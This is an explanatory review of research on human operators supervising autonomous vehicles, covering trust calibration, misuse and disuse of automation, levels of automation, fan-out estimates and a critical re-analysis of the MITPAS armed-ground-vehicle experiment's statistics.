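# Measuring teams of human operators and autonomous vehicles, and whether operators learn when to rely on automation

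## Supervising autonomous vehicles: the task and its terms

Vehicles that drive, fly or aim by themselves still work under human supervision. An operator gives the vehicle a task, follows its progress on a screen and takes over when the automation falls short. Research on this work belongs to human factors, the study of how people and machines perform together. Much of it concerns when the operator should leave the machine alone and when they should step in.

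Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, describe a simulation in which a reconnaissance platoon has to make a route through a village safe and one operator controls its unmanned ground vehicle. The operator sends the vehicle to a checkpoint, where it picks out an attacker, aims, fires and goes on to the next, six in all. Meanwhile, the operator watches a tactical map, the vehicle's camera feed and a display of its current target, supplies and malfunctions. If the vehicle is slow to find a target, the operator can select one by hand or turn the vehicle to face the enemy. If it keeps missing, the operator can drive it closer with a joystick. But driving takes time, and the operator is told to take over only when that will shorten the mission. So after every miss, the operator has to guess whether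 the vehicle will hit the target sooner if left alone.

MITPAS was a simulation environment with tools for recording and scoring how teams of people and unmanned vehicles perform, in training and in operations. Perceptronics Solutions, a company in Sherman Oaks, California, built it for the US Army's Simulation and Training Technology Center, which funded the work.

### Supervisory control and mixed initiative

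Supervisory control means directing and monitoring automation instead of doing the work by hand. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisor roles. The supervisor plans what the automation will do, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes to correct it, and learns from the outcome, usually in that order. Poor planning or instruction leaves the supervisor with more to monitor and correct later.

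The military is interested in this arrangement partly because it could reduce staffing. Freedy and colleagues point out that "unmanned" vehicles need many people, some to operate them, others to use the information they report, and others to command. In 2007 the US armed forces were under orders to cut manning, and planners hoped that a few operators with many vehicles would act as "force multipliers". Chen and colleagues expected battles to involve hundreds of unmanned vehicles, with single operators supervising several of them on top of their other duties. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, give safety as a second motive and find both motives in civilian as well as military projects.

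How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on how much attention each one needs. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, participants redirected missiles in flight while answering messages, and their performance did not decline until they had more than about 16 missiles. Chen and colleagues review other studies that found lower limits for unmanned aircraft, and the limits fell as the aircraft required more manual work. An operator who checks and corrects everything can handle only one vehicle, so automation reduces the number of operators only if each can leave most vehicles alone most of the time while still doing some checking.

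A mixed-initiative team is a team of people and machines in which either side can start a task, take it over or hand it back. Barnes and colleagues distinguish it from two simpler arrangements. In an adaptive system, software monitors the surroundings or the operator's mental state for a trigger such as overload, takes over some functions, and returns them once the trigger has passed. With adjustable autonomy, the operator chooses when to hand over control, for instance by calling up a prepared manoeuvre. A mixed-initiative system may use both methods, but its defining feature is that the person and the software share decisions in real time. Freedy and colleagues' ground vehicle is a limited example, since the operator can take work from the vehicle but Freedy and colleagues describe no case of the vehicle taking work from the operator.

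Barnes and colleagues insist that the human keeps ultimate control, and compare the software to a soldier under a commander. Their own example of missile defence does not quite fit this comparison, because the operator can override the system only until a critical time limit, after which the defences act automatically. From then on, humans have control only in the sense that somebody approved the rule beforehand.

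### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the automation, whatever the person's attitude towards it. People tend to rely on what they trust, but Lee and See distinguish the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow.

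Suppose an operator supervises four ground vehicles. She has watched the third one miss at short range all morning and does not trust its aim. Then the first vehicle slides into a ditch. While she frees it with the joystick, she lets the third keep choosing targets and firing because she can't control both at once. She is relying on a vehicle she distrusts. Someone who later counted her interventions would find none for the third vehicle and might well conclude that she trusted it.

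Operators may also trust an automatic function without using it. Lee and See mention operators who mean to use such a function but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. In work from 1992 that Chen and colleagues cite, Lee and Moray found that operators used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and tended towards manual control when their self-confidence was greater, so operators may override a machine they trust.

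An operator relies on automation appropriately by leaving the task to it when that gives the better expected result, and intervening when it does not. Even poor automation can be the better choice if intervening takes too long. Suppose that a ground vehicle, left alone, needs 60 seconds on average to hit its target, but would need only 30 from closer range. If driving it closer takes 20 seconds, the operator should take over, which saves 10 seconds on average. If driving it closer takes 40 seconds, the operator should leave it alone even if it keeps missing, because taking over would add 10 seconds on average. Since these are averages, an operator can be right to leave the vehicle alone and still see it have an unlucky run.

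To make the comparison, operators need to estimate their own performance as well as the machine's. Chen and colleagues' rule is that operators should intervene when their own decision is more likely to be correct than the machine's, but they add that people are bad at judging their own accuracy and often rate it too high. Many of the experiments they review found that operators intervened too little, although overconfidence alone would lead them to intervene too much.

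### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for these errors come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it properly or lets it bias decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, although the word can suggest sabotage or recklessness. In one of their examples, the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

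False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. For example, a hypothetical warning system might catch 99 per cent of real faults and sound falsely on only 1 per cent of normal readings. If one reading in a thousand comes from a real fault, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the alarms is being reasonable, but will also ignore the real ones.

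Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human, without regard for how well people do the resulting job. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. The term is a useful corrective because the other two place the fault with the operator.

Whether operators rely too much or too little on automation depends on the conditions they work under, not just on their temperament. In experiments from 2001 that Chen and colleagues describe, Dzindolet and colleagues gave people an automatic aid for recognising targets. Participants who decided before seeing the aid's answer tended to stick with their decision, even when it was worse than the aid's. When the answer appeared together with the scene, participants tended to over-rely on it. Workload is one explanation, since reconsidering a decision takes effort and accepting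 a ready-made answer saves it. Consistent with this, operators in a 1993 experiment misused automation when they had several tasks, but not when they had one.

Workload does not fully explain when operators rely on automation. In a 2007 study by Beck and colleagues, 84 per cent of participants tended to disuse a target-detection aid even though they knew it was better than they were. Chen and colleagues call this an intent error and attribute it to a wish to keep control of the decision. In an evaluation error, by contrast, the operator misjudges which option is better. Better information about the machine would correct evaluation errors, but would not be enough on its own to correct intent errors.

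### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts the automation and how well the automation performs its task without help (its capability). Lee and See show this on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse.

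They add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between degrees of capability. An operator who gives a trust rating of 60 to a vehicle that hits its target one time in five, and 65 to one that hits nine times in ten, has poor resolution, even if one of those ratings is about right. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right part of the machine at the right time. An operator with high functional specificity can trust a vehicle's driving and distrust its aim. With high temporal specificity, the operator also trusts the aim less when fog comes down and more when it lifts. A single overall level of trust, however well chosen, is of limited use to somebody supervising a vehicle that drives, searches and shoots.

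Researchers often treat calibrated trust as the goal. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of highly automated driving, describes it as an exact correspondence between trust and the system's capabilities, reflected in the absence of both misuse and disuse. But if trust and reliance are distinct, calibrated trust does not guarantee that absence. The operator with the vehicle in the ditch had well-calibrated trust in the third vehicle, yet it went on shooting badly. It is also unclear what an exact match between a questionnaire score and a hit rate would be, since they have no common unit. Calibration probably helps people rely on automation appropriately, but measuring it does not replace checking what they did.

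The idea of trust calibration has outlasted the systems for which researchers developed it. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the open challenges in a field for which researchers now prefer names such as "human-machine teaming" and "human-autonomy teaming".

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages of handling information: gathering it, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the ground vehicle, cameras and sensors gather the data, software works out which objects are enemies, a further step selects one of them, and the gun turns and fires. A designer can automate any of these stages and leave the rest to a person. Barnes and colleagues consider filtering information a good candidate for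 automation, whereas choosing an action with serious consequences usually calls for human oversight.

Each stage can also be automated to a different extent. For decisions and actions there is a scale of ten levels, which Chen and colleagues give in a slightly modified form:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
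| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its software so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the operator |

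Operators and designers often use the terms management by consent, where the machine waits for approval (roughly levels 3 to 5), and management by exception, where it proceeds unless someone stops it (roughly level 6).

*What to Automate* (2013) defines a level of automation as a division of control between human and machine. The level doesn't measure the machine's competence, which can vary independently. A vehicle that fires without asking and usually misses has a high level of automation but low competence, while a system that nearly always proposes the right target but waits for a person to press the button has a low level and high competence. In the MITPAS simulation, the experimenters varied only competence. The vehicle aimed and fired by itself at every setting, and did it well, moderately or badly. Confusing level with competence can lead people to treat a machine's freedom to act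 as evidence that it is competent enough to be given it.

The scale describes designs better than it predicts results. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning say such models have "questionable predictive value", drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control. Experiments with unmanned aircraft give them some support. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that operators destroyed the most targets per missile fired under management by consent, but in their 2004 experiment it had no significant advantage over management by exception. Chen and colleagues report that participants in the later experiment hardly used the automated aid under either arrangement.

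## How the performance of a human-machine team is measured

A supervised vehicle may finish its mission quickly because the operator is good, the vehicle is good, or nothing went wrong. Freedy and colleagues therefore built two kinds of measure into MITPAS. Measures of performance describe the operators' skills, their strategies and the steps they take. Measures of effectiveness describe what the team achieved, which also depends on the equipment, the surroundings and luck.

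### The MITPAS model

The model has three levels: the individual operator, the human team, and the humans and robots together. Its performance measures fall into three classes that roughly follow these levels. Human team processes are how people work with one another, vehicle management and control is monitoring and directing the vehicles in real time, and human-robot team processes are how people interact with the robots. The last two classes overlap, because an operator who takes the joystick after a run of misses is both controlling a vehicle and interacting with a robot.

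Measures of effectiveness come in two kinds. Mission effectiveness is success by objective military criteria, such as whether a route is safe. Behavioural effectiveness is how well the whole system behaves on the battlefield.

The model includes measures of performance because it is meant for training. An instructor who knows only that a mission took nine minutes can't tell the operator what to do differently. Freedy and colleagues concentrated on measures of the operators' work that are closely linked to results, since operators can change what these measure and doing so is likely to improve the results.

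They also planned a weighted score that would give each team an overall level of proficiency and a pass or fail. In 2007 they had not yet set the weights. They meant to estimate them from simulations by finding how strongly each measure was linked to the outcome. In the simplest version, an assessor would multiply each measure by its weight, add the results and compare the total with a pass mark.

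Such weights would be hard to set. Manual driving probably shortens missions if the vehicle often misses but wastes time if it rarely does, so the weight for manual driving would have to change from positive to negative as the vehicle becomes more competent. A single total also lets good radio communication make up for a failure to notice a malfunction, unless the assessor sets a minimum mark for each.

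Part of the model went untested in the MITPAS experiments because they had only one real participant at a time, and so no human team to assess. An experimenter called the Battlemaster ran the scenario and sometimes also acted as platoon leader, and the controller of the unmanned aircraft was simulated.

### From an event to a report

The simulation runs on OneSAF, a military simulator that supplies partly autonomous units. A scenario composer sets up the mission, and an interface passes events from the simulation to a data logger. An analysis engine then applies the MITPAS measures to the log and produces team performance reports.

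Suppose the vehicle misses an enemy 200 seconds into the mission. The operator takes the joystick at 206 seconds, drives 30 metres closer and hands back control at 226 seconds. The vehicle hits the enemy at 235 seconds. The logger records each event and its time, and the analysis engine can calculate from the log that the operator overrode the vehicle once, after a 6-second delay, and drove for 20 seconds, and that the enemy survived for 35 seconds after the miss. The override, the delay and the driving time belong under performance in the report, and the enemy's survival time belongs under effectiveness.

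The log doesn't show whether the override was a good idea, since the vehicle might have hit the enemy at 215 seconds if left alone. It also doesn't show what the operator was doing in the 6 seconds before she took over. She may have been deciding whether to intervene or looking at another screen. To find out, researchers have to ask operators or watch them more closely.

### Workload and situation awareness

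The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also compare these six items in pairs, choosing which of the two contributed more to their workload, and these choices set the items' weights in an overall score. Participants in the MITPAS experiment filled it in after every trial.

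The questionnaire is easy to administer and does not interrupt the mission, but one rating per trial hides changes within it. Nine quiet minutes and one frantic minute may produce the same score as ten moderately busy minutes, even though the vehicle is at greater risk during the frantic minute. A low score may mean that the operator has everything under control or that the operator has stopped checking. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that situation awareness can fall when workload is high, because tasks compete for attention, and also when workload is low, because operators become bored and complacent.

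Researchers can use a second task to measure how much attention a robot takes without relying on the operator's opinion. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest having people do mental arithmetic or read email while they control a robot. If a new control screen lets them do more arithmetic without slowing the robot down, the robot must be taking less of their attention. This is a good way to compare two designs, but it doesn't measure what the operator understands about the robot.

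The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests that understanding directly. The experimenter interrupts the simulation, asks the operator about the situation, and compares the answers with the simulator's records. In MITPAS, the questions included how many enemies the vehicle had detected, which enemy posed the largest threat, and whether the vehicle would kill more enemies in the next minute. Answering them requires perception, understanding and prediction, the three parts of situation awareness.

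SAGAT covers only the moments when the experimenter stops the simulation. In the MITPAS experiment this happened about halfway through each trial, so an operator who lost track of the vehicle two minutes later could still get a perfect score. Freedy and colleagues also doubted that a total score was sensitive enough. Operators may see an enemy without understanding what it means for the mission, and a total score doesn't separate seeing from understanding. Some questions were also easier to guess than others because they had different sets of possible answers. An operator who noticed nothing but always answered that the vehicle would kill more enemies in the next minute would often be right if the vehicle was good.

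Freedy and colleagues thought they might need more questions, more interruptions and scenarios longer than the 10 to 15 minutes they had used. For later experiments, they planned a less obtrusive method built into the task. Real missions would need a similar method, because operators can't stop to answer questions during a battle.

Eye tracking can measure continuously where an operator is looking. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that records operators' gaze while they supervise several robots. Afterwards, operators replay the recording and explain why their attention shifted. The software then marks further shifts and looks for patterns, which the operators confirm or reject. Such a recording could show whether the operator in the earlier example was looking at the vehicle during those 6 seconds, but not, by itself, whether she understood what she saw. Her explanation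 would depend on her memory, as answers to NASA-TLX do.

### How many vehicles one person can run

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control effectively, depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance to an acceptable level.

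Suppose that each vehicle has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds. Once the operator has dealt with one vehicle, she has 60 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can deal with 60/15 = 4 others. Adding the original vehicle gives five:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same answer from the share of the operator's attention that each vehicle takes. A vehicle that needs 15 seconds out of every 75 takes up 20 per cent of her time, so five vehicles take up all of it. That would leave her no time for radio messages or anything unexpected. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard the operator should have three vehicles, which take up 60 per cent of her time, because a fourth would raise this to 80 per cent.

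The simple formula also assumes that vehicles ask for help one at a time and that the operator always notices. In practice, two vehicles may need her together, so that one has to queue, or a vehicle may be in trouble without her knowing. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays as waiting time (WT). If WT is 15 seconds, fan-out drops to three:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3

This correction is rough. While one vehicle waits, the operator is busy with another, so the same seconds count as both interaction and waiting. Waiting time also grows with the number of vehicles, so a value measured with four vehicles may be wrong for three or eight. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

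In an experiment to see how much waiting matters, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Three people used a text table of the schedule, three a timeline, and three a timeline that recommended changes to avoid busy periods. For the remaining three, the automation armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

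Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier mission and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out in the harder mission by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display, and by 36 per cent even when the automation fired by itself. Participants with the recommendations spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

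Three people used each display, so the differences found between displays may be due to the people who used them. The large share of unnoticed problems is harder to dismiss because it did not differ significantly between the displays. But the researchers counted a problem as unnoticed when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so they may have mistaken some silent thinking for inattention.

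### Where fan-out estimates fail

The formula applies to identical vehicles with separate tasks. For mixed teams, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses a different test, which requires that each vehicle can run unattended for as long as the operator needs to deal with all the others. A team made up of two vehicles from the example above and a third that needs help after 20 seconds would fail, because the operator needs 30 seconds to deal with the first two.

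Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and on how the operator gives instructions. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes using a joystick, instructions for the next junction, or a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds without attention in a moderately complex maze, a robot following waypoints was still working at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while robots guided by the other two methods had stopped or almost stopped making progress. The advantage of waypoints shrank when eight people drove a real robot around a condemned building, because the robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise and it sometimes misplaced the waypoints. Junction-by-junction instructions initially gave better performance than waypoints in this test, but performance still fell faster once the operator looked away.

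A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator could then control more robots, but each would take longer to reach its destination.

Crandall and colleagues also tested whether measurements of single robots could predict how a team would perform. They used data from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would finish a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams that relied mainly on junction-by-junction instructions finished much sooner than predicted because the robots' tasks were not really separate. Any robot could collect any target, so operators spread the robots out, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest.

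Operators' trust also affects the estimate. Suppose that a vehicle can run alone for 60 seconds but a distrustful operator intervenes every 20. Measuring neglect time from her behaviour gives 20 seconds, which lowers the estimated fan-out from five to about two (20/15 + 1 = 2.3), although the vehicle's competence hasn't changed. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, accounts for this by splitting neglect time into what the robot can do and how the operator distributes attention. The robot's capability sets the potential fan-out, and how well the operator's attention matches that capability sets the actual fan-out. In three experiments, this model predicted fan-out better than older models, which overestimated it. The model also covers operators who command robots in groups. Perkins found that grouping is necessary for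 controlling large numbers of robots but makes it harder to see and direct individual ones.

### Common metrics

Results are hard to compare when researchers each choose their own measures, so *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) proposed a shared toolkit. The toolkit groups its measures by task (navigation, perception, management, manipulation and social interaction), whereas MITPAS groups them by who is acting. One navigation measure is the ratio of the operator's time to the robot's. If five minutes of planning lets a robot drive for an hour, the ratio is 1 to 12. Another navigation measure is the number of unplanned interventions per unit of time.

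The management measures are the most relevant to supervising several vehicles. They include fan-out, whether the operator chooses a suitable level of autonomy, and how long the operator takes to respond when a robot needs help. Steinfeld and colleagues divide this response time into the time for the request to arrive and the times for the operator to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. If a response takes 20 seconds, the breakdown shows whether to improve the data link, the alarm, the display or the controls.

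In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings look for classes of measures that can show how many robots a team should have, how much autonomy to give them, and when that autonomy should change. Separate measures are more useful for these decisions than the single score planned for MITPAS, which would better suit an instructor who has to pass or fail a trainee.

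Experiments that use the same measures can still differ in other ways. Steinfeld and colleagues warn that a slow or unreliable data link can affect people's performance considerably. One operator may score worse than another only because her video arrives a second late, so researchers have to report such conditions along with the scores.

### Comparing the team with the human and the machine alone

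Judging whether an operator and a machine should work together requires comparing the team's score with two baselines, the human working alone and the machine working alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

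One of the experiments shows why both baselines matter. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. The AI improved the participants' results, but they made its results worse. When the same researchers used the same design for identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent.

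This pattern held across the collection. On average, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the hotel and bird results, but it remains a hypothesis.

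Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. They checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the exact figures may change. The second figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The rest, more than nine in ten, had no result for the AI alone, so they can show whether AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI.

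*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 2024 collection and disputes its pessimistic conclusion. It argues that many of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had turned out well, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Supervisors of vehicles often get this feedback, since they can see whether a shot hits, so they may do better than the average in the collection. The collection is also an imperfect guide to supervisory control, because about 85 per cent of its comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options and few participants had to divide their attention among moving machines.

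To get a baseline for the vehicle alone, experimenters can run the same missions without overrides. If the vehicle never finishes some of them, they can set a time limit and count completed missions. For a human baseline, the operator can drive and aim by hand, but this makes little sense for someone with eight vehicles and may be impossible. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that either the human or the machine could not do alone. The MITPAS experiment had an operator in every trial, so it could show how teams changed with the vehicle's competence but not how much the operator added.

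The machine-alone baseline is useful even where law or safety requires a human supervisor. If the vehicle would finish an ordinary mission in 400 seconds by itself and the team takes 430, supervision adds 30 seconds. Those responsible can then decide whether supervision protects against rare failures well enough to justify the delay.

### Good missions with poor supervision

Even with baselines, the result depends on what the experimenters count as success. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, had 16 people send simulated robots into a building to collect tokens. Any robot still inside after eight minutes was lost. Each person did this with two, four, six and eight robots. The number of tokens collected peaked at about six robots, but the number of robots lost rose with every increase in team size. When the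 researchers subtracted lost robots from tokens, teams of four to six robots scored best.

A minute-by-minute record of the operators' actions showed how they lost the robots. With eight robots, most operators sent too many into the building and then spent the last minute hurrying them out, often without tokens. Only three operators kept some robots back. The final score showed that the larger teams did worse, but it took this record to identify what to teach the operators.

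Poor supervision is harder to detect when the automation works well. Suppose one operator watches a vehicle closely and rightly leaves it alone, while another spends the mission reading messages. If the vehicle hits every target, both operators have the same mission time and the same number of overrides. The second may even get a better NASA-TLX score, having found the job easier. These measures can reveal the second operator's inattention only when the vehicle fails.

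If a vehicle fails seriously in one mission out of 50, 20 missions have about a two-in-three chance of passing without such a failure (0.98 to the power of 20 is about 0.67). An operator who never checks the vehicle could easily have a perfect record after those 20 missions. Steinfeld and colleagues suggest creating events in which the robot can't succeed without human help, and seeing whether the operator and robot switch to the right level of autonomy. Such a test should also include missions that the vehicle can complete alone, because otherwise an operator could pass by taking over every time.

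## An experiment with three levels of vehicle competence

In the main MITPAS experiment, the vehicle could handle some missions largely by itself, but in others it almost always missed unless the operator helped. Freedy and colleagues concluded from how operators adjusted that people compensate for a bad vehicle only if they can recognise how bad it is, that first impressions last, and that people can trust a machine to fail predictably. But the experiment had only 12 participants, and other explanations fit its results at least as well.

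### Set-up

The participants were eight men and four women aged 18 to 25, most of whom had played computer games for several years. They spent about an hour and a half learning to use the control station, and the experimenters taught them to recognise the symptoms of poor targeting and poor firing. Each participant then ran 15 missions, five each at low, medium and high vehicle competence. Each mission had six enemies and ended when the vehicle reached a second checkpoint. Operators had to judge when an override would save time. They also had to report every kill, target override and checkpoint arrival to the Battlemaster, so they could not give the vehicle all their attention.

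Freedy and colleagues describe the settings as three levels of "targeting and firing" competency, but the factor they analyse is firing competency. The results are therefore about how well the vehicle hit its targets, and it is unclear whether the vehicle also found targets more slowly at the lower settings. Freedy and colleagues also give no hit rate for any setting. "Medium" could mean that the vehicle hit half the time or nine times in ten, and operators should have acted very differently in those two cases.

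The three levels came in six possible orders, and each participant apparently finished all five missions at one level before starting the next. Every mission had its own arrangement of enemies, so operators could not memorize the positions. But Freedy and colleagues do not explain how they assigned these arrangements. If the first low-competence mission always used the same hard arrangement, the later missions would go better even if nobody had learned anything. Fatigue may have mattered too, since 15 missions of 10 to 15 minutes take 2.5 to 3.75 hours.

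### Results

Low-competence missions took much longer than the others at first but became shorter over the five trials. The average time to kill an enemy also fell. Workload ratings started high and dropped to about the level of the other two settings. At medium competence, performance hardly improved.

Participants rated their trust in the vehicle after every mission. At low competence, the average rating rose from 58 after the first mission to 78 after the fifth. At medium competence, it declined slightly but stayed near 85, and at high competence, it stayed near 90.

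The order of the levels affected how far people drove the vehicle by hand. At medium and high competence, people who had started with the high-competence vehicle tended to do little manual driving, while those who had started with the low-competence vehicle did more. At low competence, people drove less by hand if they had started at that level.

The total score for situation awareness did not differ significantly between conditions, but the results for two individual questions were significant. On a question about perceiving the current situation, correct answers rose from about 60 per cent in the first trial to 80 per cent in the fourth, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth. When asked to predict whether the vehicle would kill more enemies in the next minute, participants were right about 85 per cent of the time when the vehicle's competence was medium or high, but about 60 per cent of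 the time when it was low.

These two results may be due to chance. Freedy and colleagues list 11 questions, and testing each for an effect of competence, an effect of trial and an interaction between the two would take 33 tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two of those tests would come out significant even if neither competence nor trial had any effect.

### Problems with the statistics

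Freedy and colleagues used analysis of variance, which calculates a ratio, F, of the differences between conditions to the variation that the conditions don't explain. How large F must be to count as significant depends on two numbers called degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of conditions and the amount of data.

The paper reports 1 and 8 degrees of freedom for four of its main results. With those degrees of freedom, F would have to exceed 5.32 to be significant at the 0.05 level and about 25 at the 0.001 level. The largest of the four F values is 4.90, so they can't produce the printed p-values.

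A misprint would explain this. To test whether the three competence levels changed differently over five trials, the first number should be (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8. The second should be 48, because 12 people divided among six orders leave 12 − 6 = 6 degrees of freedom, and 8 × 6 = 48. It seems that someone put a 1 where the 8 belonged and the 8 where the 48 belonged. Recalculating the p-values both ways supports this:

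| Result | F | Printed p | p with 1 and 8 | p with 8 and 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 3.83 | below 0.05 | about 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| Time to kill an enemy | 3.68 | below 0.05 | about 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| Workload | 4.90 | below 0.001 | about 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| Trust | 4.68 | below 0.001 | about 0.06 | below 0.001 |

With 8 and 48 degrees of freedom, all four printed p-values are correct, and only workload and trust reach the 0.001 level, as printed. The result for manual driving, F(1,10) = 8.68, seems to contain the same mistake, since the first degrees-of-freedom value should be (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10. The result is significant with either the printed or the corrected degrees of freedom.

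Some doubt remains after correcting the misprint, because this kind of test assumes that the difference between any two conditions varies from person to person by about the same amount. When that is false, researchers reduce the degrees of freedom to compensate. The harshest correction would reduce them from 8 and 48 to 1 and 6. F would then have to exceed 5.99 to be significant, and none of the four results does. Freedy and colleagues do not mention a correction. A milder one might well leave all four significant, but checking this would require the original data.

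The conclusions also go further than the tests support. A significant result for mission time shows only that times did not change in the same way at all three competence levels over the trials. Freedy and colleagues report no separate tests of whether times fell at low competence or stayed steady at medium competence.

The small sample matters most for the effect of order. If the experimenters divided participants evenly, two people had each order and four started at each level. One person who enjoyed using the joystick could noticeably change the average for that person's order. People also differ in how readily they trust machines. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of an automated aid for a recognition task, measured this tendency in about 75 people and checked that those with more reliable aids were not more trusting to begin with (p = 0.40). Freedy and colleagues report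 no such check, though it would have been of little use with two people per order.

A replication would best settle these doubts, but no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The same team presented a companion paper, *Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration* (Freedy, DeVisser and colleagues, 2007), at a symposium in Orlando in May 2007. It describes a decision-based measure of trust and two initial experiments in the MITPAS simulation. These are probably the 12-person experiment and a small study of one operator's overrides, so the paper should not count as independent support.

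The US Army has since studied trust in crews with real armed vehicles. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) discusses live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The exercises were meant to assess what the crews and vehicles could do at the time, not how operators respond when an experimenter changes a vehicle's competence.

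### Compensating for a bad vehicle

Freedy and colleagues attribute the shorter missions at low competence to operators learning to drive the vehicle closer to its targets, where it hit more often. They add that this only partly made up for its poor aim. They think operators failed to adjust at medium competence because the vehicle's behaviour was harder to characterise. It missed only sometimes, so operators had more trouble telling when it needed help than they did with a vehicle that nearly always missed.

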